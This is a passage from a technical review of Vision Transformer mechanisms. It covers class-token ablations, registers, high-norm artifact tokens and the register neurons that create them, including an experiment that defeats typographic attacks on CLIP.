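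They then set the attention weights from each patch to every other patch to zero, and the rate fell to 0.12%, about chance. When they instead removed the attention weights between the patches and the class token, the rate did not change, although they give no figure. They concluded that patches need other patches, but not the class token, to build a representation of the category.

The first of these results bears on the relay claim. With attention among the patches removed, information could pass from one patch to another only through the class token. The patches and the class token could still attend to each other, yet almost none of the patches identified the category. A relay through the class token was therefore not enough to replace direct attention between patches.

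But the fall to chance probably overstates how much the patches depend on one another's content. Suppose a patch normally gives 0.05 of its attention weight to itself and 0.10 to the class token. Setting the other weights to zero leaves only 0.15 of the total, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one makes each almost seven times larger. Either way, later layers receive states unlike those in training. The comparison is also uneven, because one intervention removes all the other patches and the other removes a single token.

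A milder experiment on the same model gives a better idea of what patches gain from one another. Vilas and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines to delete either the object patches or the surrounding context patches from the input. Deleting the context lowered the rate among object patches from 71.91% to 44.70%, and deleting the object lowered the rate among context patches from 56.24% to 38.68%. Context patches therefore often identify the category even without any information from the object, which suggests that the model associates typical surroundings with each category.

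The unchanged rate after cutting off the class token is easier to trust, because an abnormal input would tend to lower it. The late-insertion experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues lends some support, since patches that had gone through 11 layers without a class token still supplied most of the information needed for the prediction. But the rate in ViT-B/32 only measures whether the correct category comes first, so the patches may have lost information about position, texture or object boundaries without changing the rate.

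Similarity between patches and the class token is not evidence that the class token relays information between patches, either. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that background patches in a supervised ViT-B/16 correlated strongly with the class token, even though masking those patches in the input image barely affected accuracy. The paper infers that information about the object had spread into the background. The result in ViT-B/32 suggests that this information can spread directly from patch to patch.

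### Zeroing the class token in DINOv2 and DINOv3

In self-supervised models, patch tokens are usually used for dense prediction (tasks that need an answer for each part of an image). Parodi and colleagues set the class token to zero after every layer and measured how well the patch tokens from the last layer performed on three such tasks.

For segmentation, a linear probe assigned each patch to one of 21 categories in PASCAL VOC 2012. It was scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the Jaccard similarity of the predicted and true areas, averaged over categories. The correspondence task used two altered views of one photograph and matched each patch in the first view to the most similar patch in the second. A match was correct if it lay within one patch of the right position. The third task used SPair-71k, which pairs different photographs of the same kind of object, such as two cats.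 There, the allowed distance was a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box.

| Model | Segmentation | Correspondence between views | SPair-71k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-S | 70.8 → 33.7% | 72.0 → 56.1% | 38.5 → 15.6% |
| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-S | 71.3 → 70.7% | 69.1 → 68.3% | 35.7 → 35.2% |
| DINOv3, ViT-S | 78.5 → 78.5% | 78.9 → 78.2% | Change of 0.4 pp |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 72.0 → 46.1% | 72.9 → 58.9% | 41.2 → 21.3% |
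| DINOv2 with registers, ViT-B | 72.3 → 72.3% | Negligible change | +0.1 pp |
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 83.4 → 82.8% | 77.1 → 79.5% | −0.1 pp |

In the small DINOv2 model without registers, segmentation fell by 37.1 pp and correspondence by 15.9 pp. In the small models with registers, no task lost more than 0.8 pp. (Parodi and colleagues report the small DINOv3 model's change on SPair-71k as a gain in the text but a loss in the table.) The pattern holds at ViT-B size, though segmentation in the model without registers fell less, by 25.9 pp, and correspondence in DINOv3 rose by 2.4 pp. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers "buffer" the patch tokens against dependence on the class token.

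The correspondence losses are more convincing evidence than the segmentation losses that the patch tokens themselves changed, because matching compares the tokens directly and needs no trained probe. The size of the segmentation loss also depends on the measure. The losses with and without registers differ by only 10.7 pp in the paper's significance test, but by more than 36 pp in mIoU. The test probably counts individual patches, many of which show background, while mIoU gives rare and common categories equal weight.

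### Missing content or a harmful zero vector?

The zero vector may itself have harmed the patches, as it did when it replaced the registers. Parodi and colleagues found that zeroing the registers lowered segmentation scores by up to 30.9 percentage points, while milder replacements had almost no effect.

They did not report the corresponding controls for the class token on dense tasks. They did replace it with its mean, but reported only classification, where the fall to chance follows from the design. The 37.1 pp loss could therefore have at least three causes, which further experiments could separate:

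| Possible cause of the loss | Mean class token | Class token from another image | Attention to the class token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches need global content from this image | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Patches need a familiar token to attend to, whatever the image | Little loss | Little loss | Loss |
| The zero vector disrupts the patches | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |

In the second case, patches would attend to the class token when a head has nothing useful to collect. Registers could take over this role, which would explain why zeroing the class token does so little in models that have them. The table is a simplification, since a mean or shuffled class token can itself do harm, so a loss from either would need further investigation. If neither caused a loss, however, that would be strong evidence against the relay claim for this model.

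The evidence so far suggests that missing content is not the whole explanation. In the small DINOv2 model without registers, the class token mostly attends to itself in the early layers, and a probe can recover the category from it only in the last two layers. Before then, the class token seems to contain little image-specific information for patch tokens to read.

The harm from a zero vector depends on its position. Zeroing four random patch tokens in the same model lowered classification accuracy by only 0.8 pp, from 73.2% to 72.4%. If the zero vector causes the damage, it must be because patches interact with the class token differently than they do with ordinary patches. This control measured only classification, so it does not rule out greater damage to dense tasks.

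Parodi and colleagues also compared attention patterns before and after zeroing the class token. In the last layer, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.026 in DINOv2 with registers and 0.010 in DINOv3. Zeroing the registers instead gave 0.144 and 0.177. They take this to mean that the class token mainly collects information and that the other tokens depend little on it. These figures cover only the models whose dense performance hardly changed. Repeating the measurement in DINOv2 without registers would show whether its large loss came with disrupted attention.

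### Supervised and self-supervised models

Vilas and colleagues removed attention weights and tested for the category, while Parodi and colleagues inserted a zero vector and tested segmentation and matching. The difference in intervention or in task could explain the contrast between their results, so it would be premature to conclude that self-supervised patches need the class token and supervised ones do not. Running both interventions and both kinds of task on one supervised and one self-supervised model, neither with registers, would separate these explanations.

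DINOv2's training could make patches depend more on the class token, because a summary of the whole image could help the student predict the patches hidden from it. But training on hidden patches doesn't necessarily make the class token a useful source of that summary. A masked autoencoder (MAE) also learns from hidden patches, by reconstructing their pixels, and *Beyond [cls]* (2024) reports that its class token attends mostly to itself and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches. It can therefore pass back little more than a faint average of the image. In models trained to match the representations of different views, the class token attends less to itself and more to the patches in deeper layers. These attention measurements show what the class token could pass on, but not whether the patches use it.

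The evidence for the effect of registers comes from comparing separately trained models, as Parodi and colleagues acknowledge. DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in patch size, position encoding and training method, so registers may not be the only reason zeroing doesn't affect it.

### Models trained without the route

A ViT that averages its final patch tokens has no class token to attend to. If patches needed one to exchange information, such models should perform worse. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that models with and without a class token worked about equally well with suitable learning rates, and *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports similar performance. The latter work removed the class token to save memory. The hardware padded the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so adding a class token to 256 patches could increase memory use by up to 50%.

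Some comparisons favour leaving the class token out. In *Scalable Vision Transformers with Hierarchical Pooling* (2021), the smallest DeiT model performed better without one, and *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports slightly higher accuracy and much better resistance to adversarial images, which are subtly altered to fool the model. These gains are usually attributed to the change in how the model produces its output. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) notes that an average of the patch tokens stays the same when its inputs move to other positions, whereas a class token has to learn this. The gains may therefore be unrelated to whether patches can read the class token.

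Vilas and colleagues also examined the patches of an average-pooled ViT-B/16. After the last layer, 52.09% of them identified the correct category, compared with 67.04% in the version with a class token. Patches can evidently represent the category without a class token. The lower rate is weak evidence that a class token helps, because average pooling only requires the average of the patches to favour the correct category, so many individual patches can be wrong.

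These comparisons test classification. For dense tasks, the most relevant experiment is in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, where Marouani and colleagues trained a ViT-L with the DINOv2 method but used CaiT's late class token, which the patches never attend to.

They trained each design with and without an attention bias, which gives every head one extra learned key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$. The output for token $i$ becomes

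$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j + a'_i\mathbf{v}'$$

where the weight $a'_i$ comes from comparing the token's query with $\mathbf{k}'$ in the same softmax. The extra key and value are the same for every image. They give tokens somewhere to put attention, but cannot pass on any image content. The table gives the results, with mIoU for the three segmentation datasets (ADE20K, Cityscapes and VOC) and average precision for object detection on COCO. The last two rows are for models with separate processing of the two kinds of token.

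| Design | ImageNet | ADE20K | Cityscapes | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.3% | 45.7 | 64.2 | 82.1 | 45.6 |
| Class token after the patch layers | 84.0% | 43.5 | 63.7 | 80.8 | 43.1 |
| Standard, attention bias | 85.4% | 46.2 | 65.2 | 82.2 | 46.0 |
| Class token after the patch layers, attention bias | 85.2% | 45.3 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| Separate processing | 85.3% | 47.3 | 66.6 | 83.7 | 46.8 |
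| Separate processing, attention bias | 85.2% | 48.4 | 67.4 | 84.0 | 48.2 |

Without the attention bias, preventing patches from attending to the class token lowered segmentation scores by 1.3 points on average. With the bias, segmentation scores fell by 0.2 points on average, and detection improved by 0.8. The bias, a learned constant, thus made up for most of the segmentation loss. This fits the idea that patches benefit mainly from having a familiar place to attend to, and much less from the global content in the class token.

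The result may not hold for the already trained DINOv2 models that Parodi and colleagues altered. A network trained without this route can adapt to its absence, the ViT-L is much larger than the models they tested, and each design appears to have been trained only once. Even so, the loss after retraining was only about one point, so dense prediction in general is unlikely to require patches to attend to the class token. The loss of 37.1 pp would then mostly reflect how one particular trained network responds when its internal state is damaged.

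### Separate processing for class and patch tokens

Marouani and colleagues thought there was a better remedy than removing the route. Their design keeps attention in both directions but gives the two kinds of token separate weights in some steps, so the model need not use capacity to tell them apart.

Giving each kind of token its own normalization parameters in every layer of the ViT-L with attention bias raised the average segmentation score from 64.5 to 65.6 and lowered average depth estimation error from 1.232 to 1.178, with only 0.05% more parameters. ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. Also giving each kind its own linear maps for queries, keys and values in the first third of the layers raised the segmentation score to 66.6, with 8% more parameters and no extra computation.

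Extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. With separate query, key and value maps but shared normalization, segmentation was 64.7, barely above the standard model. Separating the MLPs as well added many more parameters without improving segmentation further. Marouani and colleagues also tried separating whole layers in addition to the normalization, which gave 65.7 in the first half of the network but only 64.5 in the second half. They suggest that early separation matters because the class token starts as a learned vector and the patches start from pixels, so the two differ most in the early layers.

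Separate processing also helped a DINOv2 ViT-L with four registers, raising ADE20K from 45.6 to 47.5 and VOC from 82.2 to 83.6 while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 85.3%. Registers therefore do not remove all the conflict between class and patch tokens, even though they appear to protect patches from the effects of zeroing the class token. In a supervised DeiT-III ViT-B, VOC rose from 48.9 to 50.7, but the larger DeiT-III model did not benefit. Marouani and colleagues attribute this lack of benefit to the absence of a training objective for the patches, whose segmentation performance declined late in training with or without separate processing.

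Separate processing outperformed the late class token on every segmentation dataset, which could mean that patches benefit from attending to the class token when the two are processed separately. But the two designs also differ in how the class token develops, and the loss applied to the class token can shape the patches during training because the class token attends to them. Training the separate-processing model with attention from the patches to the class token blocked would isolate the effect of that attention.

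## What happens when high-norm artifact tokens are removed, replaced or moved?

The attention bias that Marouani and colleagues added to DINOv2 gives every token a constant to attend to. Many large models trained without registers or such a bias seem to use a few of their own patch tokens, the high-norm artifact tokens, as a substitute. In an OpenCLIP model, switching off the neurons that create these artifacts lowered zero-shot accuracy by 15.7 percentage points. Moving the artifacts to an extra token outside the image did not lower accuracy, and neither did replacing them with a constant key and value. The model therefore needs something to fill the artifacts' role in attention, but ImageNet classification doesn't seem to need the image information that probes can recover from them.

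### Where artifact tokens arise

Darcet and colleagues discovered the artifacts while investigating why LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2. The artifacts were the roughly 2% of DINOv2's output patches whose norms were about ten times those of the rest.

The norm cut-off of 150 was picked by hand, and other models need different values. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the tokens with the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. This makes models easier to compare, but the rule would label 2% of tokens as outliers even in a model without artifacts.

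Artifacts depend on both model size and length of training. In the giant DINOv2 model, the high norms appeared only after the first third of training. The training objective also seems to matter, since masked autoencoders had no artifacts even at size Large. Darcet and colleagues suggest that this is because the masked autoencoder loss applies only to individual patches and never requires a summary of the whole image. But the original DINO does train such a summary and has no artifacts either. Darcet and colleagues say they could not fully determine which aspects of training are responsible.

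The patches that became artifacts already resembled their neighbours just after the patch embedding, before any attention. Artifacts also appeared more often near the image border, where most photographs show background. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens had high norms.

Which patches become artifacts can depend on the training code as well as on image content. In the official DINOv2 model, artifacts appeared more often in vertical stripes across the image. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to code that shrank the grid of position embeddings without smoothing it first. Training with smoothing removed the stripes but not the artifacts.

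### What probes recover from them

To find out what information artifact tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from the giant DINOv2 model. For the classification tests, they picked one artifact token or one ordinary patch token at random from each image and used it to represent the whole image.

| Probe accuracy | Ordinary patch | Artifact token | Class token |
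|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Aircraft model | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| Bird species | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

Probes predicted the positions of artifact tokens less accurately than those of ordinary patches, and reconstructed their pixels with a higher error (25.23, against 18.38). Uniform patches should be easy to reconstruct, so the higher error suggests that the network has discarded or overwritten the original content. The tokens instead hold information about the whole image. For example, a probe on the final state of a patch of empty sky identified the aircraft's make and model in most images, although the patch's pixels contain no such information.

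The advantage on ImageNet was 3.2 percentage points, far less than on the finer distinctions. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) later found a larger gap in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. They probed a DINOv2 ViT-L and measured an ImageNet accuracy of 84.5% from an artifact token, 73.3% from a patch at the image's centre and 85.6% from the class token.

Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network stores global information in high-norm patches and later retrieves it. The probes support the claim about storage, but probes alone can't establish that the network retrieves the information.

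### Training with registers

When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with registers, the high norms moved from the patches to the registers, along with global information about the image. A probe for identifying aircraft models reached 73.3% accuracy on an artifact token in a DINOv2 model without registers, and 71.1% on the register in a model with one register.

Adding registers hardly changed the ordinary patches. Their accuracy on the aircraft test was 15.5% without registers and 14.5% with one. Probes also recovered their positions about equally well, at 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four. Registers therefore seem to keep the network from overwriting a few patches, without changing what the rest contain.

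The effect on performance depended on the model and the task. In the table, the ImageNet and segmentation scores come from linear probes, and object discovery is the share of VOC 2007 images in which LOST correctly located an object.

| Model, without → with registers | ImageNet | Segmentation, ADE20K | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, ViT-B | 84.7 → 84.7% | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1% |
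| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 78.2 → 78.1% | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 84.3 → 84.8% | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4% |

Adding registers barely changed classification scores, including OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy (59.9% without registers and 60.1% with them). Object discovery with LOST improved greatly in DeiT-III and DINOv2, because LOST compares every patch with every other and a few extreme patches can distort its results. DINOv2 with registers still scored below the 61.9% reported for the original DINO.

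Adding registers did not improve object discovery with OpenCLIP, possibly because LOST used the value vectors from attention for this model. When Darcet and colleagues mapped the keys and queries of OpenCLIP without registers, artifacts appeared as spots in the background, but they did not stand out in maps of the values. The value projection seems to remove most of what is unusual about an artifact token, so the token can attract attention without contributing an unusual value. This observation is based on visual inspection, but it could also help explain why the contribution maps of Gandelsman and colleagues, which include the values, matched objects better than raw attention did.

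A model can adapt to registers during training, so the comparison doesn't show what an existing network would lose if its artifacts were removed. Measuring that loss requires intervening on a model that has already been trained.

### Overwriting two coordinates in CLIP

The high norm of an artifact token comes from very large values in very few of its coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found fewer than four of these values, called massive activations, per image in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and none in a masked autoencoder of the same size. They appeared in the same coordinates for every image, although the patches varied, and they stayed close to their average values over 1,000 images.

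Sun and colleagues set the two largest massive activations in CLIP ViT-L to either zero or their mean values at layer 13, where they first appear, and let the later layers recompute. Zeroing them significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while using the means had a negligible effect.

The same contrast is extreme in language models. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the massive activations lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. This control is weak, because the median activation is only about 0.2 and zeroing it hardly changes anything. The test with means is more informative, because it shows that the network needs these activations to be large but not to vary.

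Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are fixed biases, constants that the network adds whatever the input. Layer normalization suggests how a large coordinate could have this effect. Suppose that one of the 1,024 coordinates of a ViT-L token is 200 and the others are about 1 in size, with an average near zero. Then

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{200^2 + 1023}{1024}} \approx 6.3$$

Normalization divides every coordinate by this number, so the large coordinate becomes about 32 and the others shrink to about 0.16. The normalized state is nearly the same for every image, and so are the key and value computed from it. Sun and colleagues observed this pattern directly in LLaMA2-7B, where two coordinates stood out after normalization and the rest were close to zero.

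Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces $\sigma$ to about 1, which makes all the other coordinates about six times larger at the input to the attention step. The token also stops providing its usual constant key and value. Either change may cause the loss from zeroing in CLIP.

The example also shows how an artifact can act as a constant and still hold information about the image. The small coordinates can vary between images, and a linear probe can give them large weights. The experiment on CLIP replaced the massive activations with their means but left the small coordinates unchanged. It therefore shows that the size of the massive activations need not vary, but not whether later layers use the rest of the token's content.

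### The neurons that create the artifacts

Editing two coordinates leaves the artifact on its patch. To control where artifacts form, Jiang and colleagues looked for the components that produce them. Working mainly on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they recorded the largest patch norm after each attention and MLP step over 1,000 ImageNet images. The norm jumped after the MLP in layer 6. Strong attention from the class token to single patches appeared after this jump, which suggests that the high norm causes the attention rather than the reverse. In DINOv2 ViT-L, the jump came after the MLP in layer 17.

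They compared the average activation of every neuron in that MLP at the highest-norm artifact and at a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons in OpenCLIP, and fewer than 25 in DINOv2, were consistently very active at the artifact. Maps of where these neurons fired matched the positions of all the artifacts in an image, not just the highest-norm one.

Jiang and colleagues turned this observation into a search for what they call register neurons. The search runs as follows:

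1. For each of $M$ images $x$, list the set $O(x)$ of positions whose token norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP, 150 for DINOv2).
2. For every neuron $n$ in every layer $\ell$ up to the point where artifacts form, average its activation $p_i^{\ell,n}$ over those positions and over the images:

$$s^{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{|O(x)|}\sum_{i \in O(x)} p_i^{\ell,n}(x)$$

3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, ten in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2.

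In OpenCLIP, the search covered only layers up to layer 5, one layer before the norms jump. Changing neurons in those layers automatically changed the activations in layer 6, so the artifacts result from a short chain of neurons over several layers.

### Moving an artifact to another patch

A high score only shows that a neuron is active where artifacts form. To test whether register neurons cause the artifacts, Jiang and colleagues changed their activations during the model's run. For a chosen target token $t$, they took each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to $t$ and set the neuron to zero everywhere else:

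$$p_t^{\ell,n} \leftarrow \max_i p_i^{\ell,n}, \qquad p_i^{\ell,n} \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq t$$

The target patch then acquired a high norm and received strong attention from the class token, while the largest norm among the other patches fell. This worked for randomly chosen patches in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2. With several targets, the artifacts could be arranged in the shape of a heart. The mechanism also works outside the uniform background where the network may normally create artifacts.

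Two controls on OpenCLIP used random neurons instead of register neurons, with the same number in each layer. The first copied each random neuron's highest activation to the target token, which did not acquire a high norm. Register neurons fire much more strongly than most, so the failure could have come from the weaker signal. The second control therefore gave the random neurons the high activations of the register neurons, and again the artifact did not move.

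The difference must lie in the fixed vector that each neuron adds to a token's state. The vectors of the register neurons that Jiang and colleagues examined had very large entries at the same few coordinates, while those of random neurons did not. This links the register neurons to massive activations, which also occupy a few fixed coordinates.

### Removing the artifact or moving it off the image

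Jiang and colleagues added one token to the input sequence and moved the artifacts from the image to that token. This "test-time register" requires no training and starts as a vector of zeros. They compared it with setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, which prevents the artifacts from forming.

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Where the artifact's role goes | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Patches in the image | 71.3% |
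| Register neurons set to zero | Nowhere | 55.6% |
| Activations moved to an added token | One token outside the image | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero, attention bias added | A constant key and value in each head | 71.3% |

Removing the artifacts lowered the model's accuracy by 15.7 percentage points, or about a fifth. Moving them to an added token instead left accuracy at 71.3%. In a larger OpenCLIP model, ViT-L/14, accuracy stayed at 76.4% after the same move.

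Zeroing and moving can be compared unusually cleanly because both silence the register neurons at every image patch. Accuracy fell only when no token received the high activations, whereas it should have fallen in both cases if the patches needed these neurons for their own content. The network evidently needs some token to carry the artifact, but that token doesn't have to be an image patch.

For the last row of the table, Jiang and colleagues tested what the artifact contributes. They recorded the keys and values of the test-time register and averaged them over 1,000 images. They then removed the added token, set the register neurons to zero and inserted the average key $\mathbf{k}'$ and value $\mathbf{v}'$ into each head. The formula is the same as for the attention bias in the DINOv2 experiments of Marouani and colleagues, but $\mathbf{k}'$ and $\mathbf{v}'$ are averages from a trained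 model instead of learned parameters. No token in any layer had an extreme norm, and the model recovered all the lost accuracy.

Like the learned version, this bias can't pass on any image content. The test therefore replaces more than the experiment on massive activations, which changed only two coordinates of each artifact token. Here, a constant replaces everything that other tokens could receive from the artifact. OpenCLIP doesn't need the artifact's image-specific content for zero-shot ImageNet classification, even if a probe could decode it.

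The result is limited because other tokens may hold the same information, making the artifact's copy unnecessary, and because the test did not cover segmentation or other dense tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested the attention-bias method on one model and describe it as preliminary. In related work on language models, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that small GPT-2 models trained with an explicit attention bias performed as well as standard ones and developed no massive activations.

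It is less clear why a constant makes a difference of 15.7 pp. The constant may control how much a head writes into each token. If an artifact that receives 0.6 of a token's attention disappears, the contribution of the other tokens grows by a factor of 2.5, much as it does when an experimenter blocks attention to registers. A head that normally responds weakly to an image would then write a lot into every token, and the next layer would receive the altered states. The value $\mathbf{v}'$ may also supply a vector that later layers depend on.

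### How well the added token replaces an artifact

The test-time register took on the properties of the artifacts it replaced. In DINOv2 ViT-L, an ImageNet probe reached 84.5% accuracy on both the test-time register and an artifact token, compared with 83.1% on a register from a model trained with four registers. Accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 84.6% whether the test-time register started as zeros, the average patch or random numbers with the patches' mean and spread, presumably because the large activations soon outweigh everything else in the token.

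One added token was also enough. When Jiang and colleagues divided the register neurons among up to five tokens, the tokens' total contribution in the last attention layer barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.985 to that of a single token. A single artificial token built from the largest coordinates of four trained registers matched their contribution less closely, with a similarity of 0.834, so trained registers probably do more than hold large activations.

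For DINOv2, moving the artifacts brought most of the benefits of training with registers. The ADE20K segmentation score rose from 48.2 to 49.1, matching the model with trained registers. Object discovery on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% with trained registers, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%. For OpenCLIP, object discovery changed by only 0.1 pp, and trained registers had not improved it either. The DINOv2 gains came from editing a finished model, so differences between training runs cannot explain them. They are good evidence that the artifacts had been harming the patch features that LOST, the object discovery method, compares.

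Jiang and colleagues also edited the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They moved the activity of 100 of the roughly 100,000 neurons in this encoder, a CLIP ViT-L/14, to an added token and withheld that token from the language model. The average score over eight benchmarks was 46.2 both before and after the edit. If the language model had relied on global information stored in the artifacts, withholding the token that took over their role should have lowered the scores. The benchmarks cover many kinds of questions, including ones about charts and text in images, so this extends the result beyond ImageNet categories.

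### Placing artifacts on misleading text

If the network overwrites a patch's content when turning the patch into an artifact, placing an artifact on a patch should erase what that patch shows. Jiang and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image leads CLIP to misclassify it. For example, CLIP may classify a photograph of a dog as a cat if "cat" is written across it.

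They used OpenAI's CLIP and RTA-100, a dataset of about 1,000 such images from 100 categories. They located the largest area of text in each image with text-recognition software and moved the artifacts onto the patches there. For comparison, they covered the same area of the input image with its average colour.

| Intervention | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Text covered in the input image | 7.6% |
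| Artifacts moved onto the text | 7.5% |

Moving the artifacts worked as well as covering the text, although it changed only about 0.02% of the neurons. Most of the information in the affected patches evidently never reached the prediction. This agrees with the position and pixel probes, and adds causal evidence that an artifact displaces local content. Little of the word's influence can have spread to other patches before the artifacts formed, since anything copied earlier would have survived.

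The experiment explains why artifacts usually do little harm to classification. In an ordinary image, they form on plain background, where there is little information to lose. They would do more harm if they regularly formed on the object, though the experiment did not show whether forcing them there makes the model fail to recognize it.

### Removing artifacts only in the final layers

Some interventions remove artifacts and improve performance. Replacing artifact tokens with nearby ordinary ones, only in CLIP's final layers, reportedly increased how often the correct match came first in COCO retrieval, from 35.33% to 37.47% of queries. Jiang and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Nakamura and colleagues, who suppressed artifacts by changing attention in the last layer and obtained better clusters of similar images.

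This result is compatible with the 15.7 pp loss because the two interventions act at different depths. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, artifacts form about halfway through the network. Silencing the register neurons removes the artifacts from all the later layers, and each layer passes its altered states to the next. Replacing artifacts in the final layers leaves them in place for most of that stretch, so the middle layers have already used them, and few layers remain in which an error could grow.

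Removal may even help at that depth, because CLIP's last four attention layers write most of the image content directly into the class token. If an artifact takes 60% of the class token's attention, replacing it with an ordinary token returns much of that attention to patches with usable content. The same shift in a middle layer would disturb the exchange among all the tokens, but in the last layer it can affect only the final summary.

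The experiments differ in their interventions and tasks as well as their timing. The late replacement inserts the state of a real neighbouring patch, which is a milder change than leaving the network with no artifact. Retrieval may also depend on scene details that ImageNet classification doesn't require. To isolate the effect of depth, an experimenter would have to make the same replacement in each window of layers in turn and measure the same task each time. If timing explains the different results, accuracy should fall for windows in the middle of the network and recover, or rise above the original, towards the end.

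### Fine-tuning and the limits of registers

Artifacts can also be repaired by fine-tuning a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. Jiang and colleagues cite SINDER, a 2024 method that does this for DINOv2. This repair suggests, as do models trained with registers, that a network depends on artifacts because of its particular weights and not its architecture. Fine-tuning is less useful for learning what the artifacts did in the original model, because the rest of the network can adapt. A test-time register is better suited to this because it keeps the original weights.

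Removing artifacts also doesn't guarantee that the remaining patches describe only their own part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* argues that object information spreads into background patches, and this argument doesn't depend on extreme norms. An added token can serve as the constant in attention that patches would otherwise provide, but ordinary attention can still carry global content into the patches. In the supervised model that Ghiasi and colleagues studied, most final patch tokens identified the correct category, far more than a few artifacts could explain.

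## Does the model use the image-specific content of its registers?

A constant key and value can take over the role of artifact tokens in OpenCLIP, a model without registers. The registers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 may also act mainly as constants. Classification, segmentation and patch matching hardly suffer when researchers replace every register with its average over many images. These tasks seem to require registers in a normal state, regardless of what they encode about the particular image. Registers do contain such information, since a linear probe can identify an image's category from a register almost as well as from the class token. Taken alone, the probe result suggests that the network stores a summary of the image there for later use. Register content does matter to decoders trained to rebuild an image from its tokens.

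### Storage or a constant bias

Darcet and colleagues proposed registers as a place for the network to store and retrieve global information. On this account, a register gathers a summary of the image in one layer, and the class and patch tokens use it in later layers. Sun and colleagues proposed instead that registers act as learned biases, giving every attention head a nearly constant key and value. Tokens would then attend to the registers and receive nearly the same vector from them on every image.

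To compare the two accounts, it helps to split the state of register $j$ after layer $\ell$ into an average and a remainder:

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell^{\,j}(x) = \bar{\mathbf{r}}_\ell^{\,j} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell^{\,j}(x)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{r}}_\ell^{\,j}$ is the register's average over a dataset, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_\ell^{\,j}(x)$ is the part specific to image $x$. Later layers need only the average if registers are biases, but they also need the image-specific part if registers are storage.

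A linear probe can separate images only by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, because the average is the same for all images. Mean-ablation removes $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and keeps the average, while shuffling replaces $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ with another image's. Zero-ablation removes both parts and leaves a state unlike any register, so it can't be used to distinguish the two accounts.

Both accounts can be partly right. A register attends to the patches in every layer, so it will pick up information about the image even if no later layer uses it.

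### What a classifier can get from registers

In the DINOv2 ViT-L probes by Jiang and colleagues, a trained register did nearly as well as the class token on ImageNet (83.1% against 85.6%). On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the register scored 93.0%, the class token 93.4% and a patch at the image's centre 88.1%. Registers clearly hold information about the whole image, but much of it is also available elsewhere, since the central patch scored highly too.

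Parodi and colleagues found category information in individual registers too. In both small models they tested, the register from which a probe recovered the most category information was also the one that changed attention patterns the most when zeroed. In DINOv3, zeroing that register gave a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.076, compared with 0.006 to 0.022 for the other three. This agreement at first suggested that registers had specialized roles. After trying milder replacements than zeroing, they treated it as a description of the registers, not as evidence that the model depends on their content.

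Register content can also help classify unfamiliar images. Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet using frozen DINOv2 models. The usual classifier input joins the class token to the average of the patch tokens. They replaced the patch average with the average of the four registers and tested the classifiers on three harder datasets. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they were difficult for classifiers, ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. The table shows how accuracy changed when the register average replaced the patch average.

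| DINOv2 with registers | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 84.2 → 83.8% | 54.6 → 57.9% | 65.0 → 68.8% | 53.6 → 55.1% |
| ViT-L | 86.7 → 85.8% | 73.7 → 75.3% | 76.3 → 79.2% | 61.9 → 62.8% |
| ViT-G | 87.1 → 86.6% | 75.4 → 78.1% | 79.1 → 80.5% | 62.9 → 64.4% |

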